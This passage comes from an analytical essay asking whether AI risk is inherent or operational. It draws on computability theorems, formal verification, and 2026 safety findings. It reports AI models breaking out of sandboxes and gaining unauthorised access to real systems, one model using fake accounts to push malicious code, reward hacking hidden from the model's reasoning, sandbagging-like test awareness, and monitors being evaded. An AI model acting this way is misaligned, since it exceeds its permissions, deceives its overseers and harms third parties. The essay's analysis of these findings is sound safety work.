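Every row in this table has a gap, and by Rice's theorem so would every row in a table of all possible programs, whichever checkers it listed. But every column here contains a success, so someone who wants to run program 2 can use checker B. The gaps don't show that some program defeats every checker, just as the lack of a master key doesn't show that some door has no key. A remainder would also require that no useful program is safe, and the gaps are no evidence of that.

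*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes a mistake of this kind when it concludes from Turing's theorem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". A computer can easily tell in advance that a program will stop if the program only runs through a list of simple instructions once.

Some individual programs are hard to certify, though. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it opens a safe, which stands for any forbidden act. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026, is that no such number exists. Anyone who certified the program would therefore have proved the conjecture. But an engineer who needs a safe program can make this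 one stop at a million. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture far beyond that, so the modified program will never open the safe.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a general version of this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers can start from parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They can build infinitely many systems this way that are aligned by construction.

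In one design by Melo and colleagues, a program called the judge checks each output of a model, and a filter replaces every unacceptable output with a harmless default. The filter works whatever the model outputs. But the model has to stop, because the judge can't check an output that never arrives. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, but an agent runs its network in a loop that might never end. They would therefore force the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that this reduces what the system can do, and that stopping makes it possible to determine whether the system is aligned but doesn't make it aligned.

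They also assume that someone has already written the judge. That is easy if the judge only has to keep a number between 0 and 1, but if it has to recognise every harm to humanity, the design assumes that alignment is already solved, much as a design does when it relies on oversight good enough to catch any misaligned system.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about restricted programs. They argue that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input, and that people can't solve problems like epidemics or climate change with anything more restricted. If true, this would be a good reason to call the risk inherent, but it is a claim about usefulness, not part of the theorem. A laptop can also run any program, but its owner can choose to install only programs that come with proofs.

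One of their examples now counts against their argument. Among very simple programs of a given size that eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most marks on a tape. No method can recognise busy beavers of every size, and in 2016 about 40 programs of one small size, with five states, had resisted all analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled them all with a machine-checked proof. The general problem is undecidable, but people could still solve these cases.

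The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a larger computer could check them all. Melo and colleagues point out that the larger computer would need an even larger one to check it, and so on. That is a serious problem in practice, but it doesn't arise if the tester assumes that any finite amount of reliable compute is available.

### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

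Several recent theorems have more specific targets. An ideal engineer could escape each of them by giving something up, though sometimes it would be something valuable.

Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. Each decision needs evidence that a computer can check in a finite time. If the rule is "never open the safe", the step at which the safe opens is evidence of a violation, but the gatekeeper can't always confirm obedience, because the safe might still open at a later step. If the rule is "eventually answer every customer", the gatekeeper can't always confirm either obedience or violation, since a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later. With a time limit, every rule becomes checkable, but for some programs the check takes almost the whole period.

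We can drop the premise that the gatekeeper must admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, not from typical ones. This is reassuring if the AI writing the programs is merely careless, but much less so if it is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

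Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as good at reasoning as people. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. People trust it if they assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve. The simplest version of the proof is for an AI that always gives the same response to the same question:

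1. Write a program G that runs the AI on G's own code to find out whether G always stops. If the AI's response is "yes", G runs forever. Otherwise G stops.
2. A "yes" would be false, so an accurate AI never gives it.
3. G therefore stops.
4. People who assume that the AI is accurate can work this out, so they can solve a problem that the AI can't.

People can be in the AI's position too. Jane can't truthfully assert "Jane will never assert this sentence", although everyone else can, and nobody would think less of her reasoning for it. An ideal engineer could drop the requirement that the AI match people on every problem, since an AI that can't certify G has lost very little. The engineer could also add a second AI that assumes the first is accurate. This second AI could certify G, though someone could write another program that it can't certify. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser versions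 of the three properties might be compatible and still useful.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates a cost instead: how many messages people and AIs have to exchange before they agree. For each task, they try to estimate some quantity, such as how good the result will be. They agree if their estimates are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. For one person and one AI with a single task that has D possible states, the number of messages that is enough grows in proportion to

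D + 1/(ε²δ²)

even if both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Suppose that the task has 30 yes-or-no features, so that D is about a billion, and that ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The second term is only 40,000, so nearly all the cost comes from D. Ignoring constant factors, a billion messages at one per second take 34 years. With 40 features, the figure is about 35,000 years.

Much of this communication is needed only because the person and the AI are assumed to start with different beliefs. If they start with the same ones, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson puts the number of messages at about 1/(δε²), or 2,000, however large the task is. An ideal engineer could also choose tasks with fewer states. Nayebi does prove that no procedure can avoid the communication that exponentially many tasks or agents require, but agreement is still possible if the tester grants unlimited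 time. Unlimited compute is not enough, because one of the two has to be a person, who can't answer any faster.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but expects a general AI to rewrite itself. No algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether the next version will be safe. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve this, because people would have to verify the supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

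This is too strong when applied to individual systems. Suppose a program prints 2 and rewrites itself into a program that prints 4, which rewrites itself into one that prints 6, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it will never print an odd number. An ideal engineer could similarly let an AI make only changes that are proven safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts such methods as sacrifices, which is fair, because the AI would have to forgo many good changes that nobody could prove safe.

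Other results show that a task is difficult rather than impossible. Großmann (2026) surveys many of them in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. In one result, researchers constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, though engineers with unlimited compute could use an inefficient filter. Großmann thinks such results make a general guarantee of alignment unlikely, but adds that they describe worst cases and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

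### Yampolskiy's wider case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued more broadly that people will never fully control advanced AI. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and stops at a gym because exercise would be good for the passenger. Yampolskiy thinks none of these gives people both safety and control, because people give dangerous orders, and if the AI overrides those orders, people are no longer in control.

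He also offers a short proof that explicit control is impossible. If someone orders the AI to disobey, it can't comply consistently, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it, and disobeying would mean doing as it was told. The argument works, but it applies equally to a soldier or a dog. An ideal engineer would drop the requirement that a controlled system carry out contradictory orders.

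Yampolskiy's stronger point is that people shouldn't build a superintelligence on the assumption that they can control it, since nobody has shown that they can. That may be good advice, but, like Bess's doubt about guarantees, it doesn't show that any risk would remain under ideal engineering.

Melo and colleagues cite a survey of impossibility results that Yampolskiy wrote with Mario Brcic, and their reply applies to much of it. Collecting more results about arbitrary AI doesn't prove anything about every AI, just as ten proofs that there is no master key don't show that any door lacks a key. But Melo and colleagues prove their point with neural networks in general and simple filters, and they haven't shown that their set of provably aligned systems includes anything as capable as the AI that worries Yampolskiy.

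### Proofs about real software

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. This used to take so much work that few people attempted it. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found and fixed bugs in some of them. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the length of Claude's proofs at a billion lines.

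The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where testers feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they address whether the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all.

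In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues described formal verification as available only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. The libraries in Anthropic's project are ordinary software, written in languages that can express any program. Rice's theorem still holds, but the main obstacle to verifying such libraries had been the amount of labour, which is an operational limit.

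More of it may disappear soon. Anthropic's proofs are about a model of a RISC-V processor, which is relatively simple. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Leip believes is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a more complicated and much more widely used design.

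People don't have to trust the AI that writes the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. Kokotajlo's estimate of what a billion AI researchers could do depends on their being aligned and honest, but that condition matters much less for research that consists of proving a precise statement.

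### The specification

A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that such a proof does not show whether the specification fits the world. His example was an American early-warning system in Greenland, which reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. The designers had not allowed for the moon in the specification, so a proof that the software met it would not have helped.

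Specifications can be wrong even in mathematics, where the things to specify are much simpler. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) for OpenAI's AI-written papers did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, but mathematicians can confirm that it proves the right thing because the hypothesis is short and they have known it for more than 160 years. Nobody has a comparable statement of "this AI will not harm humanity".

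Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. This bottleneck is partly operational, because engineers who knew everything discoverable could describe many harms far better than anyone can today. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, and it turns out that an unnoticed pathogen in the wild relies on a very similar one. Better knowledge of pathogens would fix that specification.

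Ideal engineering would not fix every specification. Großmann considers a pathogen that emerges only later, and an AI whose actions change what people value. If people's values are settled only after the AI has influenced them, even ideal engineers can't fully describe those values beforehand. Hänni similarly doubts that any protocol could deal with ways of thinking that don't exist yet.

But safety may not require a complete specification of what people want. Proving that a program never makes a memory error is worthwhile, even though people want much more from software than that. To prevent one particular catastrophe, engineers might need to specify only that an AI never sends a message out of a sealed room. An incomplete specification makes a risk inherent only if no useful system of the class can be safe without the missing part. That is plausible for an AI that runs a country, but much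 less so for one that checks proofs.

### The machine and the world

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. Their knowledge of the machine comes from evidence and is never as certain as a proof.

Proofs about real software always depend on assumptions of this kind. The Ethereum Foundation lists the assumptions behind one set of proofs about a system called SP1, including the correctness of the proof checker, of the translation of the official RISC-V specification, and of parts of the system that handle memory. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a case where such an assumption failed, found by running many test inputs through a verified version of zlib, a data-compression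 program. The proof had not covered Lean's runtime, the supporting software on which the program ran, and the tests exposed a memory error there.

Engineers can remove assumptions from a proof one at a time, but they can't remove all of them. Leip's group, for example, works on compiled code, so its proofs don't depend on the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. But a proof that a memory chip works starts from premises about electrons, which have to come from observation. This is true even for ideal engineers, so some uncertainty is inherent in proof as a method.

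That uncertainty need not amount to much risk. If a proof rules out a harm whenever its assumptions hold, then

remaining risk = chance that an assumption fails × chance of harm if one does

Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false, and a 5% chance that the system runs into the false assumption if there is one. The risk is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which people accept from many machines. But the 5% figure depends on what the system is trying to do. Ordinary software runs into a false assumption only by accident, whereas a capable AI with a reason to escape might look for one. If the AI always found and exploited the false assumption, the risk would be the full 1%.

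Proofs about programs normally assume that computer memory keeps its contents until a program changes them. In 2014 researchers showed that reading the same rows of an ordinary memory chip very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to take over a computer, and even a program with a perfect proof would be vulnerable.

No proof can rule out every surprise of this sort, so it matters greatly whether people would survive the first one. They survived the one in 1960, when officers doubted the warning from Greenland, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Engineers could then correct the system to allow for the moon.

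## What present experiments say about the ideal case

When nobody can write a specification, people have to judge AI by how existing systems behave. But those systems come from engineers with limited time, skill and care, so anyone who uses experimental results in the test has to extrapolate, usually from a failure rate that has fallen as developers worked harder on safety. That rate may approach zero or level off above it.

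### A curve with a floor

A simple model covers both possibilities:

failure rate = floor + a·x^(−b)

Here x is developers' safety effort, as a multiple of some starting amount. The constant a is the part of the failure rate that effort can remove, measured at that starting amount, and b determines how quickly effort removes it. As x grows without limit, the second term approaches zero, so the failure rate approaches the floor.

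In the table below, one curve has no floor, with a = 40% and b = 1. The other has a floor of 2%, with a = 38% and b ≈ 1.28.

| Safety effort (x) | No floor | Floor of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 2.0% |

Someone who has measured the rate only at the start and after a tenfold increase in effort can't tell which curve they are on. Any other floor below 4% would fit those two measurements just as well. A measurement at double the effort might even mislead them, because the curve with the floor is slightly lower at that point. So fast early progress isn't evidence that there is no floor. The difference is easy to see at a hundredfold effort, where 1,000 trials would produce about 4 failures without a floor and 21 with one. But reaching that level of effort would be hard, even if the trials themselves were easy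 to run.

The exponent b can matter as much as the floor. If the floor is zero but b is only 0.1, cutting the rate from 40% to 4% takes ten billion times the effort. Real developers could never distinguish such a slow decline from a floor. Under the idealized-engineering test, this decline leaves no remainder if effort is unlimited, but a large one if the ideal is ten thousand engineers working for fifty years.

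A floor also applies only to a particular set of methods, and a new method, such as the replacement for the sigmoid, starts a new curve. A floor under present methods therefore shows only that a risk has a grade above 1 on the scale of idealizations. The risk would be a true remainder if every method the ideal engineers could use for that class of system also had a floor.

### The rule of three

A model that passes every test may still have a true failure rate above zero. The "rule of three" gives an approximate upper bound on that rate. If the rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

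That doesn't rule out a floor on the failure rate. A model that fails 0.05% of the time has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and if people use it a million times a day, it will fail about 500 times a day. For a catastrophe, even one failure in a million may be too many, and showing that the rate is no higher than that takes three million trials. Each trial has to be realistic enough to bring out the failure and harmless enough for people to survive it, and a critical attempt can't be both.

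The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that someone would notice a failure. Incidents at Anthropic show how easily these assumptions can fail. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to be simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August that set turned out to contain a fourth incident.

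Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Applying the rule of three to all the remaining transcripts would give an upper bound of about six such incidents per billion transcripts.

This would be a serious mistake. Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, so in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to enter anyone's system. The relevant number is how many transcripts included such an opportunity, which is presumably far smaller. A single outside partner also built the tests that produced all four incidents, so the incidents were not independent. And if the initial scan cannot detect some kind of incident, it will miss every example, however many transcripts it covers.

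### Three models are not three points on the curve

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic tests what its models do when the sandbox is deliberately weak. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for the later Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

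These figures don't support the conclusion that the rate has a floor of about 3%, although they look very much like a curve levelling off there. The last two differ by only 0.2 percentage points, which chance alone could easily produce unless Anthropic ran something like 60,000 scenarios on each model.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows where to put the models on the horizontal axis, because version numbers don't measure safety effort. Developers also change the training data, model size and much else between releases, so even if they had recorded the hours they spent on safety, they couldn't attribute the whole change in the rate to those hours.

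The models' abilities differ as well. Anthropic found Opus 5 substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities, so the Opus and Mythos lines are not interchangeable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Claude model, on tasks whose results can be checked (METR, 2026). A more capable model can find more ways out of a weak sandbox, so if its rate stays at 3%, it may have become considerably more likely to stay inside when it could leave.

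The rates go up and down, but they would never rise if they depended only on effort and effort only grew. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, its tests of behaviour put the model roughly level with the earlier Opus 4.8, and the 39% came out later. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models the chance to continue sabotage already under way, and found that Mythos Preview did so at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do it at all.

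The rate also depends on what the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in a weakened sandbox, when something outside it would help. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside they behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. These results are bad news for anyone worried about any breach of the sandbox, but more encouraging if the concern is what models do afterwards.

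O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried simple measures such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and checking its actions before they ran. These cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. If a third of runs reached outside before, a 96% cut would leave just over 1%. Much of the original rate was therefore operational, at least in these scenarios. This is better evidence than the comparison of three models, because the researchers deliberately changed the safeguards and measured the effect. It still doesn't show whether more work would eliminate the last 1%.

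### Google's accidental penalty

A failure rate can also fall because the failures have become harder to see. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering.

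Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

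If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who relied on the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. They would have recorded a falling rate on the curve and might have estimated a floor near zero, while the true rate was rising.

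Applying the test requires separating the mistake from the tendency it exposed. With care, Google could have avoided the mistake by keeping the penalty away from the reasoning. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, so ideal engineers could have avoided that particular effect.

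Training tends to strengthen whatever scores well, and in this run a shortcut scored better if the model didn't mention it. More care doesn't change this tendency, because it is how training works. A closely related problem is overoptimization, in which a hard enough search for high proxy scores lowers the true score. Once developers penalise a model based on some piece of evidence, the model may learn to stop producing the evidence without stopping the behaviour.

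Ideal engineers would respond by keeping at least one source of evidence that they never train against, though it is less clear whether they could always find one. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. If this continues, developers could lose that evidence even if they never train against it. But ideal engineers might choose to build models that have to reason in writing, even if those models were somewhat less capable, so the trend in current models does not show what developers could build.

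### When fixing the mistake leaves the tendency

People disagreed in a similar way over how to describe Anthropic's incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticisms that the company told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

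A separate incident makes the fuller explanation more convincing. UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access when testing its hacking abilities, so there was no misconfiguration to blame. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model still went beyond the test's intended scope, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

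Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The tested model also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general releases, because testers need to see what the model can do. A tester who treats those safeguards as a fixed part of the class would have to measure the rate again with them on.

UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. This removes the opportunity, and probably most of the harm, but doesn't change what the model would do if it had access. If the class is "AI that works in sealed test environments", the incident was an operational failure that is now largely fixed. But many AI agents work on the open internet, and if they are the class, the tendency itself needs a remedy. The 43 runs show that one model, trained in one way in 2026, had the tendency, but not whether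 a remedy exists.

### Models that suspect a test

Experiments are weak evidence about real use if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

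A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly weaken the bound given by the rule of three. If a model passes 3,000 trials but suspects a test in 96% of them, only 120 trials show how it behaves without that suspicion. The upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is then 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 0.1%. Excluding the other 2,880 trials is pessimistic, since a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. But the remaining 120 may include trials in which the model suspected a test without writing so, and the bound could then be too low.

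In the four incidents with unintended internet access, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation. A model that believes nothing around it is real may take less care rather than more, so tests could exaggerate the danger. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Both explanations predict the same laboratory results but different behavior outside the laboratory.

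Better engineering can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying records of real work. Developers can also watch models in actual use, where there is no test to detect. Neither method shows what a model would do if it really could seize power and knew it, which is the most important case. Ideal engineers could fake that situation convincingly only if they were better at faking it than the model was at detecting the fake. Assuming they have this ability comes close to assuming oversight good enough to catch any misaligned system.

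### Low risk because of limited ability

In its risk reports, Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The second report, in August 2026, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written.

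If they are right, today's low risk is very weak evidence about the ideal case. The risk of a catastrophe can be modeled as the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. With an invented 1% chance of an attempt and a 0.1% chance of success, the risk is 0.001%. If a later model is just as likely to make the attempt but succeeds half the time, the risk is 0.5%, or 500 times as high, even though its alignment is no worse.

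Developers are also working hard to remove the protection that limited capability provides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

The class includes a system's abilities, so the results for Mythos 5.2 are about AI roughly as capable as Mythos 5.2. Using them to draw conclusions about superintelligence changes the class in the middle of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale among the limitations of its analysis. A smooth curve through earlier models would not predict such a change.

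### What researchers conclude

UK AISI says of the present position, "Alignment is not solved." Few people dispute this, but it concerns level 0 on the scale of idealizations, and researchers who accept it still disagree about the higher levels.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is among the more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (January 2026), he bases his view on measured improvements in existing models and on the prospect of AI that can do much of the remaining research. Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, thought well of existing models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). But he expected the hardest problems to come later, when people can no longer check a system's work directly and when training on long tasks may favour systems that seek power. Both essays were written before the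 incidents of summer 2026.

Leike and Hubinger could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same falling failure rate. The rate is evidence for Leike's argument, because developers need only make the next models trustworthy enough to help with the ones after. That argument would be seriously weakened if the rates stopped falling despite new methods and a great deal of automated research, or if the improvement disappeared whenever a situation gave no sign of being a test. Rates on work that people can check have little bearing on Hubinger's argument. Misalignment that came back every time developers trained on longer and more open-ended tasks, whichever countermeasure they used, would be stronger evidence of a floor.

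Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, draws nearly the same distinction as the test. He thinks that if operational excellence and genuine concern for safety are most of what is needed, Anthropic has some operational problems but could fix them. If the problems go well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone." In Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment from the new model is low. But when he discusses the tests for biological weapons, he says he expects some model to make a sudden advance one day and is not convinced that such tests would catch it beforehand.

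Some evidence indicates that developers have more control over these tendencies than the incidents suggest. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of the safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining on a large body of text and from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chosen examples. Developers choose both the text and the examples, so they can change them and see what happens. The team warns that the finding may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

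On the other side, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A floor would explain such widespread cheating, but it would be explained equally well if every developer trained models on tasks whose scoring rewards cheating. In that case, changing the tasks might remove it.

Researchers could separate these explanations better by experimenting on copies of one pretrained model, which start with equal ability, than by comparing finished products. They could give the copies one, ten and a hundred times as much safety training, using several different methods. They would then test the copies in situations taken from real use and keep one source of evidence out of all the training. If all the methods levelled off at about the same rate, that would be good evidence of a floor for models of that ability. If one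 method kept improving while the others stalled, the stalled results would reflect only the limits of those methods. If the rate was still falling for every method at a hundred times the training, researchers could conclude only that any floor lies below the last point they measured.

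## What follows from calling a risk inherent or operational

Experiments like these could take years, and governments and companies have to make decisions about AI in the meantime. Even a firm verdict would leave much open, because the test is about what ideal engineers could achieve, while a policy has to work with real engineers and the time available to them.

Let p be the chance that developers reach the level of engineering needed to remove a risk before they deploy the system. If they will deploy it either way, then

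expected risk = p × risk at that level + (1 − p) × risk under present practice

Suppose a powerful system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe under present practice and no chance at level 2. The risk is entirely operational, but if p is 10%, people still face an 18% risk. Suppose also that a program that reads X-rays would miss one tumour in ten thousand even with ideal engineering. This risk is inherent, but patients should be glad to accept it if their doctors miss more.

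### Halting work on a solvable problem

Some of the people who most want to stop the development of superintelligence think it could be made safe. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thinks alignment is solvable in principle, and MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence until it is solved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and a halt that could last for decades. Its suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a field of alignment research with years of success, a consensus that the field's methods work for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build the system cautiously.

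These conditions for ending a halt make sense only if the risk is operational. If the risk is inherent, no amount of engineering could make superintelligence safe, so nobody could ever meet the conditions and the halt would amount to a permanent ban. Whether the risk is inherent or operational therefore matters more for how a halt should end than for whether to start one.

The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

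The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues regret but consider necessary. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years at that rate, 10^22 operations would achieve what 10^24 do now, and developers could train such a model without telling anyone.

They consider even a 10% chance of extinction from AI unacceptable, so they want a halt. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want it to be able to last as long as necessary, though they grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially. They are sceptical of the shortcut Kokotajlo finds plausible, which is to have AIs do most of the alignment research, because the first AIs able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem and building better ones is more dangerous.

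A halt has serious downsides, several of which they acknowledge. People would go without the benefits of more capable AI, and governments could abuse their powers to monitor chips and researchers. The agreement might also fail. It leaves existing chips in place, so a country that broke it could move quickly, much as Davidson fears under Plan A. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give everyone else a decade or more to respond, but would also end many safe uses of AI. Someone could therefore accept that developers are unlikely to solve alignment in time and still oppose this treaty, if they expected it to collapse or thought the monitoring would do more harm than good.

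### Danger that remains under reasonable care

Lawmakers allow many activities that nobody can make safe, but often make those who profit from them pay for the damage. In American tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, a victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is an exception. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* describes the danger as "inherent" because flying rubble can hit a neighbour's house however careful the blaster is. The blaster is strictly liable, which means the neighbour doesn't have to prove negligence.

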